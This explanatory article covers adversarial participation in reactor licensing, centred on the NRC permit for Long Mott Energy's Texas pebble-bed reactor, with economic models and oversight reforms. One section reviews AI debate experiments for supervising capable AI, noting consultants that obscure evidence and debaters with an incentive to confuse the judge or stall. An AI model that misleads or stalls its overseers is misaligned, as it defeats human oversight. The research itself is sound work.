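# Adversarial participation in safety review before a high-risk technology is deployed

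## What a contested safety review is

In a contested safety review, people outside both a company and its regulator can present evidence and arguments against the company's request to use a dangerous technology before it goes into operation. A neutral decision-maker rules on the dispute. The fullest example is reactor licensing in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency led by five commissioners, decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear plant. Drug regulation, genetic research oversight and British public inquiries use looser versions of this process.

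The American terms can also be used for other technologies. The applicant is the company that seeks permission. An intervenor is an outsider whom the regulator admits as a party to the case. A contention is a specific, supported objection that the intervenor wants decided. A contested hearing is the trial-like proceeding in which the neutral decision-maker considers the contentions.

### One application, from filing to permit

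In March 2025 Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied for a permit to build four small reactors that would supply electricity and high-temperature steam to Dow's chemical works at Seadrift, in Calhoun County, Texas. The design, X-energy's Xe-100, uses helium instead of water as its coolant and holds its fuel in a bed of pebbles. Long Mott Energy applied under the older of the two American licensing procedures, which requires a construction permit to build a plant and later an operating license to load fuel and run it.

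Two lines of work then ran in parallel. One was the staff review, in which the NRC's own engineers and scientists examined the application. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews power reactor applications, and by law its reports are public (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, 2023).

The other line was the hearing process, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026) describes its early history. On June 10, 2025, the NRC announced that people with an interest in the plant could request a hearing. San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a local environmental group, requested one on August 11 and raised four contentions. It later added a fifth that drew on nonpublic parts of the application. Within days of the request, the NRC set up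 a licensing board of three administrative judges to decide whether the group could take part and to preside over any hearing.

Long Mott Energy replied that Waterkeeper had no standing (a sufficient personal stake in the outcome) and no admissible contention. The NRC staff thought that the group had standing and that narrow parts of three contentions deserved a hearing. A government shutdown stopped all NRC adjudication for 43 days. The board heard argument in December, and on January 22, 2026 it admitted Waterkeeper as a party with portions of a single contention, which concerned money.

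The NRC requires an applicant to show that it can pay for its plant, reasoning that an underfunded builder may neglect safety. Long Mott Energy asked for an exemption from the usual rule and proposed to meet a looser standard, relying largely on a federal program that it said would pay half the project's cost. Waterkeeper answered that the applicant did not qualify for the exemption and could not meet the looser standard either. The board thought both points worth deciding. According to the NRC's transcript of a later oral argument, the factual dispute had by then narrowed to whether the federal award covered at least 50 percent of construction costs.

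The board did not have to rule on the merits of either objection. The applicant supplemented its application in early March and moved to dismiss both objections as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide. The board dismissed the first in March and the second on June 25. By then it had also rejected Waterkeeper's attempts to amend its contentions and add new ones, and it closed the case. Long Mott Energy (2026), which had an interest in the result, described the admitted objections in its brief as two narrow financial claims that its supplements had cured.

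The commissioners sit above the board. Long Mott Energy had asked them to overturn Waterkeeper's admission, and the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) dismissed that appeal in August because no admitted contention remained. Waterkeeper separately petitioned the commissioners in July to review the board's rulings. The applicant opposed the petition, and the commissioners can choose whether to grant such a review. A party that loses before them can go to a federal court of appeals, where judges consider whether the agency obeyed the law and gave adequate reasons, and mostly defer to its engineering judgments.

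Meanwhile the staff had finished its environmental assessment in May, with a finding of no significant impact, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. It completed the safety evaluation on October 30, and Dow announced the permit on November 9. Dow has not decided whether to build. If it builds, its application for an operating license will bring a new staff review and a new chance to request a hearing.

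### Why an unproven reactor is hard to judge

The NRC has experience with more than a hundred commercial reactors, but nearly all of them use ordinary water as coolant. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the Texas plant is the first high-temperature gas-cooled reactor an American regulator has cleared for construction in almost six decades. The NRC had also never before approved a pebble-bed core or refueling while the reactor runs. Because plants of this kind have so short a record of failures and repairs, a reviewer has to rely on laboratory tests, calculation and the applicant's account of how the plant will behave.

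Long Mott Energy's safety argument rests largely on its fuel particles. The company expects their several carbon- and silicon-based coatings to hold in nearly all the radioactive products even during an accident, so it proposed no conventional leak-tight containment structure. Waterkeeper's expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, objected that after a loss of coolant the reactor could approach 2,000 degrees Celsius and stay above 1,800, while tests had shown the fuel to be stable only up to 1,600. At 1,800 degrees, he said, particle failures could rise tenfold or more. The company planned more tests at Idaho National Laboratory, but fuel from the commercial production line could not yet be tested because the factory had not been built.

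The board declined to admit Waterkeeper's objection because it found that Waterkeeper had criticized the design without engaging closely enough with the application. It did not decide who was right about the fuel.

Outsiders also have less information than the applicant and its suppliers, who have the design, the test results and the contracts. The regulator's staff can question the applicant from the start, but an outsider has to frame an objection from the documents available by the deadline. Waterkeeper asked for the nonpublic material on June 20 and received it on July 29, less than two weeks before its main petition was due. The application left out the federal award that was supposed to pay for half the plant. Long Mott Energy also kept changing it, filing at least four supplements to its safety analysis between September and December 2025, on fuel testing and flood levels among other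 subjects.

An error could also be severe, although how severe is part of the dispute. In construction permit cases, the NRC presumes that anyone who lives within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has standing, because a release of radioactive material could reach them. Long Mott Energy argued that the presumption did not suit a reactor whose passive safety features rule out a core melt. X-energy's design is expected to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 meters, compared with 10 miles for conventional plants. The board called the argument "not unreasonable" and noted that the NRC staff had given preliminary approval to a similarly small zone for a reactor in Wyoming. But to drop the presumption, the board would have had to accept the applicant's safety claims in order to decide who was allowed to question them. It also had no power to overturn the commissioners' precedents,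 so it applied the 50-mile rule. The commissioners later agreed that the presumption might need rethinking for new kinds of reactor, but declined to do so in this case because they feared delay.

### Staff review, public comment and the contested hearing

People often use "public hearing" or "independent review" for procedures that give outsiders very different powers. Staff review covers the whole application whether or not anyone objects. The reviewers work for the regulator and can hold up approval until the applicant supplies the information they need. They are independent of the applicant but depend on it for most of their facts. Once a contest begins, the staff also takes sides issue by issue. In the Long Mott case, it first supported admitting parts of Waterkeeper's petition, then changed its position on some of them after the applicant filed more information.

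Almost anyone can comment publicly with little effort, for example by speaking at a meeting or writing to the agency about a proposed reactor. The NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings* describes one form of comment, the "limited appearance", in which a person who is not a party may make a statement to the board if the presiding officer allows it, but may not otherwise participate. A comment can change a reviewer's mind, but it does not give its author the right to present evidence or to have a panel of judges decide the point.

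An intervenor in a reactor licensing case is a party with a right to be heard, but only on the objections, called contentions, that the licensing board admits. The intervenor must show that it has a stake in the case, state each objection precisely and support it. On admitted contentions, it may submit evidence, answer the other side's filings and obtain a reasoned ruling, which it can ask the commissioners to review. An outside evaluator who tests an AI model before release may see far more of the system than an intervenor sees of a reactor, but has no comparable right to a ruling.

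The word "hearing" can also refer to an uncontested review. American law has required a hearing on certain reactor licenses even when nobody objects. Bowen and colleagues explain that the only participants in this mandatory hearing are the applicant and the NRC staff, who by that stage have nothing left to dispute. The hearing serves as a public check on the staff's work.

### Where the hearing right came from

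Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety. It also entitled people whose interests a license might affect to request a hearing. The Commission's dual role caused trouble almost immediately, over a reactor in Michigan.

According to Bowen and colleagues, a consortium of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1956 to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor (a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes), at Newport, Michigan. The agency's expert advisers reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". The agency would show the report to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential, and the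 committee refused. The agency also refused the state of Michigan's request for a copy. In June, while the application was still under review, the agency's chairman mentioned to the committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted 3 to 1 for a provisional construction permit.

The full report came out in October, when the agency granted a motion to intervene. Labor unions took their opposition to the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961. In this early example of an intervention, the contest helped make public the doubts that the government's own experts had about the reactor, but too late to stop the permit.

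In 1957 Congress required a public hearing in every power reactor licensing case. It also made the expert safety committee a statutory body whose reports had to be public. No one opposed the license in many of the hearings that followed. In 1962 Congress kept the mandatory hearing for construction permits but required one for an operating license only if someone whose interests were affected requested it.

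Contests remained unusual for most of the 1960s. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an NRC-sponsored history, describes an unexpected boom in reactor orders at nearly the same time as environmentalism was growing into a political force. More communities faced a proposed plant just as more of their residents had come to distrust such projects. In 1969 the writers Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan warned that a single major accident could kill tens or even hundreds of thousands of Americans. In Walker's account, the agency meant to answer such fears also promoted and subsidized the industry, and both sides of the debate attacked it.

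The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, also gave opponents new issues to raise by requiring federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission complied grudgingly. Its rules required an environmental report with each application, but they let hearing boards ignore the subject unless the staff or an intervenor raised it, and they barred everyone from raising nonradiological environmental issues in hearings announced before March 4, 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the agency to court. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* that the rules violated the act and that boards had to consider environmental costs themselves, even when no one contested them.

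The Atomic Energy Commission did not appeal, and rewrote its procedures. Opponents could then dispute a plant's heated discharge water or the need for the plant, as well as the risk of an accident. Waterkeeper's fourth contention, that Long Mott Energy had understated the environmental harm of its reactors, is an environmental challenge of this kind. Congress later dissolved the commission, and in 1975 the NRC took over its regulatory work but not its duty to promote nuclear power.

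### Two claims about opposition

Supporters of letting opponents take part argue that they expose errors the applicant does not want to find and the staff may miss. The appeals court in Washington came close to this view in 1984, when it read the hearing requirement as giving the public a role in assuring that nuclear plants operate safely. Critics argue that the staff would have caught the serious problems anyway, and that the legal process mainly adds months of work and uncertainty to projects the public may need. Bowen and colleagues make a similar argument about the mandatory hearing, whose review value they call negligible, but that hearing has no opponent, so their argument does not automatically apply to a contested one.

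Another argument for hearings depends on neither claim. *Just Nuclear*, by Righetti, Lewis and colleagues, judges reactor licensing by whether it is transparent, open to participation and accountable, and finds it imperfect but respectable on those counts. A procedure could do well by that standard without making reactors safer.

Long Mott provides a little evidence on each claim. The original application had no schedule for the remaining fuel tests. Waterkeeper objected in August 2025, the staff initially agreed that something was missing, and the applicant supplied a schedule in late September. The objection very likely played a part, but the staff was reviewing the same application and could have demanded the schedule itself. The schedule also did not provide any test results. The link between the board's decision to admit the contention and the financial supplements is clearer, since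 the supplements followed within weeks.

The contest does not seem to have delayed the permit. The board closed its case four months before the staff finished the safety evaluation, and NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the agency had delivered the permit on its 18-month schedule. But the board had admitted none of the safety objections, so no judge heard Lyman and the applicant's engineers answer questions about what happens to the fuel above 1,600 degrees. A hearing on that would have tested a more central part of the design, and would very likely have taken longer.

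## Why opposed advocates may find more than a single investigator

The argument for admitting opponents to a license review is mainly about incentives. A company that wants a license has little reason to search for evidence against itself, and the regulator's reviewers may not have a strong reason either, but an opponent does. Economists have worked out when this difference should matter, and psychologists and AI researchers have tested parts of the argument in experiments.

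### Getting parties to disclose what they know

In the simplest case, the parties already hold the facts, and the only question is whether the decision-maker will learn them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties brings out all the relevant facts, assuming that a party can conceal evidence but cannot forge it.

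A shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between advocates. Suppose a regulator knows that a company has tested its reactor fuel at 1,800 degrees, but the company submits no results. The regulator can infer that the results were bad, because a company with good results would have shown them. A company with mediocre results then has a reason to show them too, so that the regulator doesn't assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to each worse set of results, until only a company with the worst possible results stays silent.

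It fails if the regulator doesn't know that the test took place, or which results the company would prefer to hide. Competition does not generally fix this, since two suppliers that both want the reactor built have the same reason to keep quiet about its fuel. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can compensate for a decision-maker's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because a fact that hurts one party then helps another, which has a reason to reveal it.

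On this account, an opponent adds most where the regulator knows least. NRC staff can tell when an application for a water-cooled reactor leaves out a standard test. They would find it harder to tell what is missing from an application for a reactor with a pebble-bed core, but the opponent may not know either.

### Paying someone to search

Many of the facts that matter in a license review take work to find. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked whether a decision-maker looking for such facts should hire one investigator to look at both sides or two advocates to take one side each. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend their model.

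The decision-maker can choose A, choose the opposing option B, or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A, for B, for both or for neither. Searching one side takes an investigator effort K and turns up proof with probability x. The decision-maker chooses A if the investigator finds proof only for A, chooses B if the proof is only for B, and keeps the status quo if there is proof for both or neither. The decision-maker cannot base a contract on how hard somebody searched or on what the evidence was worth, so any reward has to depend on the decision.

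A bonus for keeping the status quo would reward a single investigator for doing nothing, so she earns one only if the decision moves to A or B. If x is 0.3 and she searches one side, her chance of a bonus is 30 percent. If she searches both, she earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, because two successes cancel each other. The chance of that is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent. The second search takes as much effort as the first but raises her chance by only 12 points.

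The bonus must be about 8.3K for the second search to be worthwhile for the investigator. She has a 42 percent chance of earning it, so the decision-maker expects to pay 3.5K for work that costs 2K. If x is one half or more, the second search doesn't improve her chances, so no bonus of this kind will persuade her to do it.

Now suppose the decision-maker hires two advocates and pays one only for A and the other only for B. Each earns the bonus when her own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21 percent of the time. A bonus of about 4.8K covers her effort on average, so the decision-maker gets both searches for an expected 2K.

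The result is weaker for staff review than it looks because the NRC does not pay its engineers by the decision. It applies to the extent that reviewers' careers, or their agency's budget and reputation, depend on visible results such as permits issued on schedule. If a reviewer spends a month on a suspected flaw and finds that the safety margin covers it, she has little to show for the month. Professional pride, which the model leaves out, may make her do the work anyway.

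Beniers and colleagues added time to the model. If two advocates search at once and one finds proof early, the other can at best restore the status quo. She will stop searching unless the decision-maker also rewards her for that outcome, which means overpaying. The decision-maker can avoid this by letting one advocate finish before the other starts, then setting the second one's reward based on what the first one found. The disadvantage is a slower decision or, if time is short, less information. Reactor licensing also runs in sequence, with objections following the application, so some of the time a contest takes may be needed for a thorough search.

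### Who loses when nobody has proof

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute himself with one who listens to the two parties. Even assuming that the investigating arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties, Shin found the second, adversarial procedure strictly better. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule on who loses when neither side produces decisive evidence.

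A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A reactor is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The applicant can prove the truth 90 percent of the time and the opponent 30 percent, and each speaks only when the truth helps its case. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds proof 60 percent of the time, the average of the two sides' rates. When he finds none, he flips a coin, so he is right 80 percent of the time overall.

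If he instead listens to the parties and rules against the applicant when neither has proof, he never approves an unsafe reactor, and he wrongly rejects only the 10 percent of safe reactors that the applicant cannot prove safe. He is right 95 percent of the time. If he puts the burden on the opponent, he approves every safe reactor but rejects only 30 percent of the unsafe ones. He is then right 65 percent of the time, which is worse than when he works alone.

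So the burden should fall on the party more likely to have the proof. The NRC follows this rule once a hearing begins, by requiring the applicant to show that its plant is safe. But an opponent must first support its objection well enough to get a hearing, and Waterkeeper's objection about the fuel failed at that stage.

The models above also assume that a decision-maker can read the evidence correctly. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) examines a case in which each party presents only its most favorable result. The judge then has to work from two extremes, while a neutral investigator can average everything she finds. Neither method is always better. The two extremes can locate the truth quite closely if test errors have a firm limit, but they can mislead if a test occasionally goes badly wrong, because one of the advocates will find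 that test and present it.

### Experiments with people

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing these claims in the laboratory in the early 1970s. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment in which law students gathered facts about a legal dispute, some as advocates for one party and some as neutral investigators. The researchers controlled how many of the facts favored each side.

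Advocates who found mostly unfavorable facts kept looking longer than neutral investigators in the same position, as the theory predicts. But because the weaker side searched harder, the judge saw a more even case than the facts justified. An opponent of a sound reactor could distort the record in the same way, so a long list of objections is not by itself evidence of a dangerous design.

Advocates can also change the evidence they collect. In two later simulations, students watched a film of a fight, answered questions from a student playing a lawyer, and testified a week later. Witnesses whose interviewer was working for one side tended to slant their testimony toward that side. Documents and test data are probably less vulnerable to this than memories of a fight, though expert witnesses might be influenced in the same way.

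*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues, 2000) compared questioning by a judge with questioning by the opposing party. When one party knew a damaging fact and the other had no inkling of it, the judge's questioning revealed more. The adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a clue. Facts could stay hidden under either procedure, and the paper used such cases to test Shin's prediction that the two kinds of judge would respond to them differently.

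These were short exercises with simple facts, and none involved engineering. The result about clues still seems likely to carry over to licensing because the reason for it is so basic. Someone who doesn't know that a test went badly doesn't know to ask about it, although the regulator's staff can ask for everything.

### Experiments with AI debaters

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The experiments that followed come closest to a controlled test of whether a judge with limited knowledge learns more from two opposed experts than from one.

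Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models, AI systems that generate text, as the experts. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for three rounds, each defending a different answer to a question about it. The judge could not see the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model had to defend one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

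| What the judge had to go on | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate (consultancy) | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advocates (debate) | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% or more | 93% |

The human figure for the whole story comes from earlier research on the same set of questions.

When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges that heard debates became more accurate, while those that heard only one advocate became less accurate. If the same held for licensing, skilled experts would help a board when both sides had them but mislead it when only the applicant did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces many of the errors in an earlier experiment with human judges to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

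However, the table doesn't show that debate beats a competent investigator. The lone consultant is more like an applicant with no opponent than a regulator's reviewer, who has no duty to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes the similar point that forcing the consultant to argue for a wrong answer makes the experiments' comparison unfair. The judges who could read the story are a better stand-in for staff review. They did about as well as the human judges of a debate and much better than the AI judges of one.

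Later results are less favorable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did not use hidden text. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a true and a false claim in three turns of up to 100 words each.

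Human accuracy rose from 41 percent before a debate to 58 percent after it, while the accuracy of people who questioned a single consultant went from 51 percent to 49. The difference favors debate, but 58 percent is not far above chance, and part of the debate group's gain may be due to its starting ten points lower.

AI judges benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent when it judged without assigned beliefs, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though the drop was not statistically significant. None of three smaller models improved, and one fell from 72 percent to 48. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which found that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not and is unreliable otherwise. A licensing board usually knows less than the parties, who have spent years with the design, but the gap is smaller for a regulator's engineer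 who has already read the application.

### What an opponent might be worth

How much an opponent adds to a review depends on what the staff would have missed, and a rough calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose a proposed plant has a 5 percent chance of a serious defect that would eventually cause a loss of $10 billion. The staff catch 60 percent of such defects. An opponent catches 30 percent of those the staff miss, and the applicant then fixes them. These numbers are made up. The expected gain from admitting the opponent is

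0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 × $10 billion = $60 million.

If the opponent catches only 5 percent of what the staff miss, the gain falls to $10 million. If each month of delay costs $10 million, though the real figure varies widely by project, the better opponent is worth a delay of up to six months and the weaker one a delay of up to one month. If the hearing runs alongside the staff review and does not delay the license, either opponent is worth admitting as long as the hearing costs less than the gain.

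A better staff also reduces the value of an opponent. If the staff catch 90 percent of serious defects instead of 60, the better opponent's contribution drops from $60 million to $15 million. Supporters and critics of hearings can therefore agree that opponents sometimes find real problems but disagree about whether to let them participate, because they may have different estimates of how much the staff would have missed.

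The calculation leaves out several effects. An opponent may find a defect but fail to get a hearing on it, and if that happens half the time, the gain halves. A board may also order an expensive fix for a defect that does not exist. The calculation may also understate the gain, because an applicant that expects a capable opponent may correct its design before it files, and nobody would count that as something the opponent caught. The staff may work harder if they expect an outsider to check their work, or they may leave the hard questions to the outsider.

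### When the advantage disappears

The models and most of the experiments match roughly equal opponents. In Khan and colleagues' main debates, both sides were copies of the same model, but in a licensing case a local group may face a company with hundreds of engineers. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But each party's wealth limits how much it can investigate in an adversarial trial, while the state controls all the spending in an inquisitorial one. If the poorer side can't afford an expert, the second search in Dewatripont and Tirole's model doesn't happen, which is one argument for public funding of intervenors.

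Secrecy can have the same effect, even when money is no obstacle. Opposed interests bring out damaging facts only if someone other than the applicant knows them or has reason to suspect them. Waterkeeper's late access to the nonpublic parts of the Long Mott application left it little time to find the kind of clues that made the difference in Block's experiment. The models also mostly assume that nobody can falsify evidence. Emons and Fluet (2009) drop that assumption in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* and let parties misrepresent the evidence at a cost, so an arbitrator may have to choose between two slanted accounts.

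An opponent may also miss the same defects as the staff. The 30 percent in the calculation above is the share of the staff's misses that the opponent catches, not the share of all defects. An opponent who finds 30 percent of all defects adds nothing if the staff would have found the same ones. Such overlap is likely when both sides trained in the same discipline and rely on the same computer codes and test data. An opponent who uses different methods may therefore catch more of the staff's misses than a more skilled opponent who uses the same methods as the staff.

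The judges can share blind spots too. Carro and colleagues set up seven-judge panels in which every judge was the same AI model, told some of the judges to hold a false belief, and let the panel discuss a debate. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 percent of the time. Panels of human judges may behave differently, but the result is a reason to care about who sits on a review board as well as which advocates appear before it.

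Finally, the theory assumes that the parties care about the decision. An opponent who wants a project abandoned may do just as well if the case drags on until the investors leave, and an objection that takes a long time to answer can cause that delay even if it is unsound. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found a similar problem in a mathematical model of debate, in which a debater can have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing.

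Companies can also stall. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", because uncertainty about the science helped to delay regulation. In a license review the applicant usually wants a quick decision, so it is mainly the opponent who is tempted to stall. The temptation is weaker when the hearing runs alongside the staff review, as it did at Long Mott, because a longer hearing then delays the decision only if it continues after the staff have finished.

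## Review by the regulator's own staff and expert advisers

Few people outside the company study a reactor design as closely as the NRC's reviewers, who often spend more than a year on an application. The more problems they find, the fewer remain for an opponent to raise. For decades, a committee of experts and a mandatory hearing checked the reviewers' work whether or not anyone objected to the plant. In 2026 the NRC stopped using the mandatory hearing for this purpose and moved to narrow the committee's role.

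### From application to safety evaluation

The main document in an application is the safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and presents calculations of what would happen in a range of accidents. The applicant files a preliminary version when it applies for a construction permit and a final version when it applies to operate the plant. The staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, they enter it on the docket, the agency's official case file, and the review schedule starts.

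The staff then divide the report among specialists. For water-cooled plants, they use the Standard Review Plan, an NRC manual that lists what to examine on each subject and what counts as acceptable. Much of it doesn't fit a helium-cooled reactor, so the reviewers and the applicant have to work out what would adequately demonstrate safety, often in meetings before the application arrives.

When a claim lacks support, the reviewers send a request for additional information, a written question that the applicant answers on the docket. They also audit calculations and test records that the applicant keeps in its own files. An audit is quicker than written questions and lets the staff see more, but outsiders usually see only a summary of it. Because the staff must base their findings on what the applicant has formally submitted, an applicant often settles a point raised in an audit by amending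 its safety analysis report. Some amendments also address an intervenor's objection before a board can rule on it.

Reviewers redo some of the applicant's calculations. One of their tools is MELCOR, a computer code that Sandia National Laboratories developed for the NRC to simulate accidents in which a reactor overheats and releases radioactive material. Suppose, for illustration, that an applicant calculates its fuel will peak at 1,550 degrees Celsius in an accident, below the limit of 1,600, but the staff's model gives 1,640. The reviewers would then know to ask about whatever assumption causes the difference, such as how fast heat escapes through a bed of pebbles. The difference alone doesn't show which result is right.

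The regulator's staff cannot repeat every calculation, so they choose those with the thinnest margins or the worst consequences. For the rest, they judge whether the applicant's method is sound. A second calculation also cannot correct bad measurements. If laboratory tests understate how often fuel particles fail at high temperature, the applicant's code and the staff's code will both understate the radioactive release.

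The staff set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation, which explains subject by subject why the design meets the rules and on what conditions. For a construction permit, they can leave some questions open if the applicant has a research program to answer them before the plant is finished. The rules require a schedule for that research, so Long Mott Energy could satisfy the staff with a schedule for its fuel tests before it had the results.

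The risk in this arrangement came up in the first dispute over a reactor permit, for Fermi 1 in 1956. Bowen and colleagues recount that the experts who advised on the reactor were also unsure whether the evidence for its safety would be available by the end of construction. By that stage an owner has spent most of the money, and a regulator will find it much harder to refuse permission to operate.

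### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The members of the advisory committee are part-time experts, mostly senior engineers and scientists from universities, laboratories and industry. They read the application and the staff's draft evaluation, question the applicant and the staff, mainly in public meetings, and send the commissioners a letter with their conclusions, which are not binding. Unlike an intervenor, the committee can see confidential design information without a dispute over access and doesn't have to present its doubts as legal objections.

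The committee has found problems late in a staff review. In 2020 the NRC staff were close to approving a small water-cooled reactor from NuScale when the committee raised a question about boron, which the cooling water carries to restrain the nuclear reaction. In some accidents the water would boil and condense without its boron. If enough of that diluted water flowed back into the core, the reaction could restart. NuScale changed the design, but the committee wrote in July that operators trying to recover from an accident might still push diluted water into the core. The staff approved the design in August.

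Although one case can't show how often this happens, it shows that people with much the same training as the staff can catch something the staff missed, and so don't necessarily share all their blind spots.

On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to the reviews the agency considers legally necessary and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". President Trump had directed the agency in a May 2025 executive order to cut the committee to its statutory minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule will take effect on February 1, 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17.

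Under the rule, the NRC no longer has to send the committee applications to extend a plant's license. The committee also loses its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. Its reviews do not cover physical security or emergency response outside the plant. The commissioners may still ask it to study a particular subject.

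A new design like NuScale's would still go to the committee. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, called the November rule a reflection of its mission. The larger loss is probably the committee's freedom to raise subjects that the commissioners hadn't thought to ask about. The NRC estimates the savings at only about $390,000 a year, and attributes no measurable part of that to the new minimum of seven members, because the committee has been working with nine.

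### The mandatory hearing and its critics

The Fermi 1 dispute led Congress to create the mandatory hearing. In the first decades, licensing boards conducted these hearings, and some lasted for years, often because the applicant had revised its plans. In 2010 the commissioners decided to hear cases for combined licenses (single licenses to build and operate a plant) themselves. After the staff finished its review, the commissioners questioned the staff and the applicant, then decided whether the review had been adequate.

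Critics of the hearing object mainly to the time it takes. Former commissioners have claimed that abolishing it would save three to six months per application. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, puts the delay at four to seven months in *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. By its figures, the staff needed about 1,500 hours to prepare for the hearing on Hermes 1, a small test reactor, compared with an estimated 18,000 for the whole review. For a combined license, the NRC expected to spend 6,000 to 6,750 hours on the hearing, or roughly $2 million at its hourly rate.

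Most of the possible savings therefore come from shortening the delay. At an assumed $10 million a month, a delay of three to six months costs $30 million to $60 million, many times the cost of the staff's hours. The hearing added those months because it began only after the staff had finished. The commissioners could have kept the check and saved some of the time by examining completed chapters while the staff worked on the others.

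The critics also point out that the hearings never led to a finding different from the staff's. Dan Dorman, then the NRC's most senior staff member, testified that he did not think a formal hearing on an uncontested application was necessary for safety. This is fair evidence that the hearings found little, but they may have missed problems. The commissioners heard only from the applicant and the staff, who agreed with each other, so they had few clues about where to look. The record also doesn't show whether staff worked differently because they knew they would have to defend their work in public.

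The NRC first tried to shorten the process. In 2024 its lawyers recommended that the commissioners base their decisions on written submissions, and that they keep deciding on new technologies themselves but delegate repeat designs to senior staff. The commissioners adopted a written process and used it for the Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming and a second Hermes test reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule published in April, went further by removing the requirement that the person presiding over a mandatory hearing make environmental findings. The old regulations dated from the Calvert Cliffs decision. The NRC reasoned that the court had required only equal treatment of environmental and safety issues, and that since its rules no longer required safety findings in these hearings, they did not have to require environmental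 ones. The agency expected the change to save time but gave no estimate because it lacked reliable data.

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* replaced the mandatory hearing with a format similar to a town meeting.

| | Earlier mandatory hearing | Under the June 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the staff finish their review | About 30 days after the staff accept the application |
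| Who presides | The commissioners or a licensing board | A facilitator from the NRC staff, with a senior manager present |
| Who speaks | The applicant and the staff | The applicant, the staff and members of the public, for up to five minutes each |
| Result | A decision on whether the staff's review was adequate | A transcript and a staff summary that responds to questions |

The public gains something from the change. Residents could watch the old hearing but not speak at it, whereas comments that arrive in the first weeks can still influence what the staff examine. In *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises applicants to expect more questions and to follow the staff's answers closely.

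But the staff have barely begun their review when the meeting takes place, so nobody there can judge it. Three Mile Island Alert, a Pennsylvania campaign group, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) that the hearing now produces no findings and that no commissioner has to attend. An outsider who wants someone to rule on the staff's conclusions must ask for a contested hearing, and the NRC can reject the request on procedural grounds. Bowen and colleagues, who wanted Congress to abolish the mandatory hearing, had suggested that the commissioners could still evaluate the staff's reviews in public meetings, but the June policy doesn't include this step.

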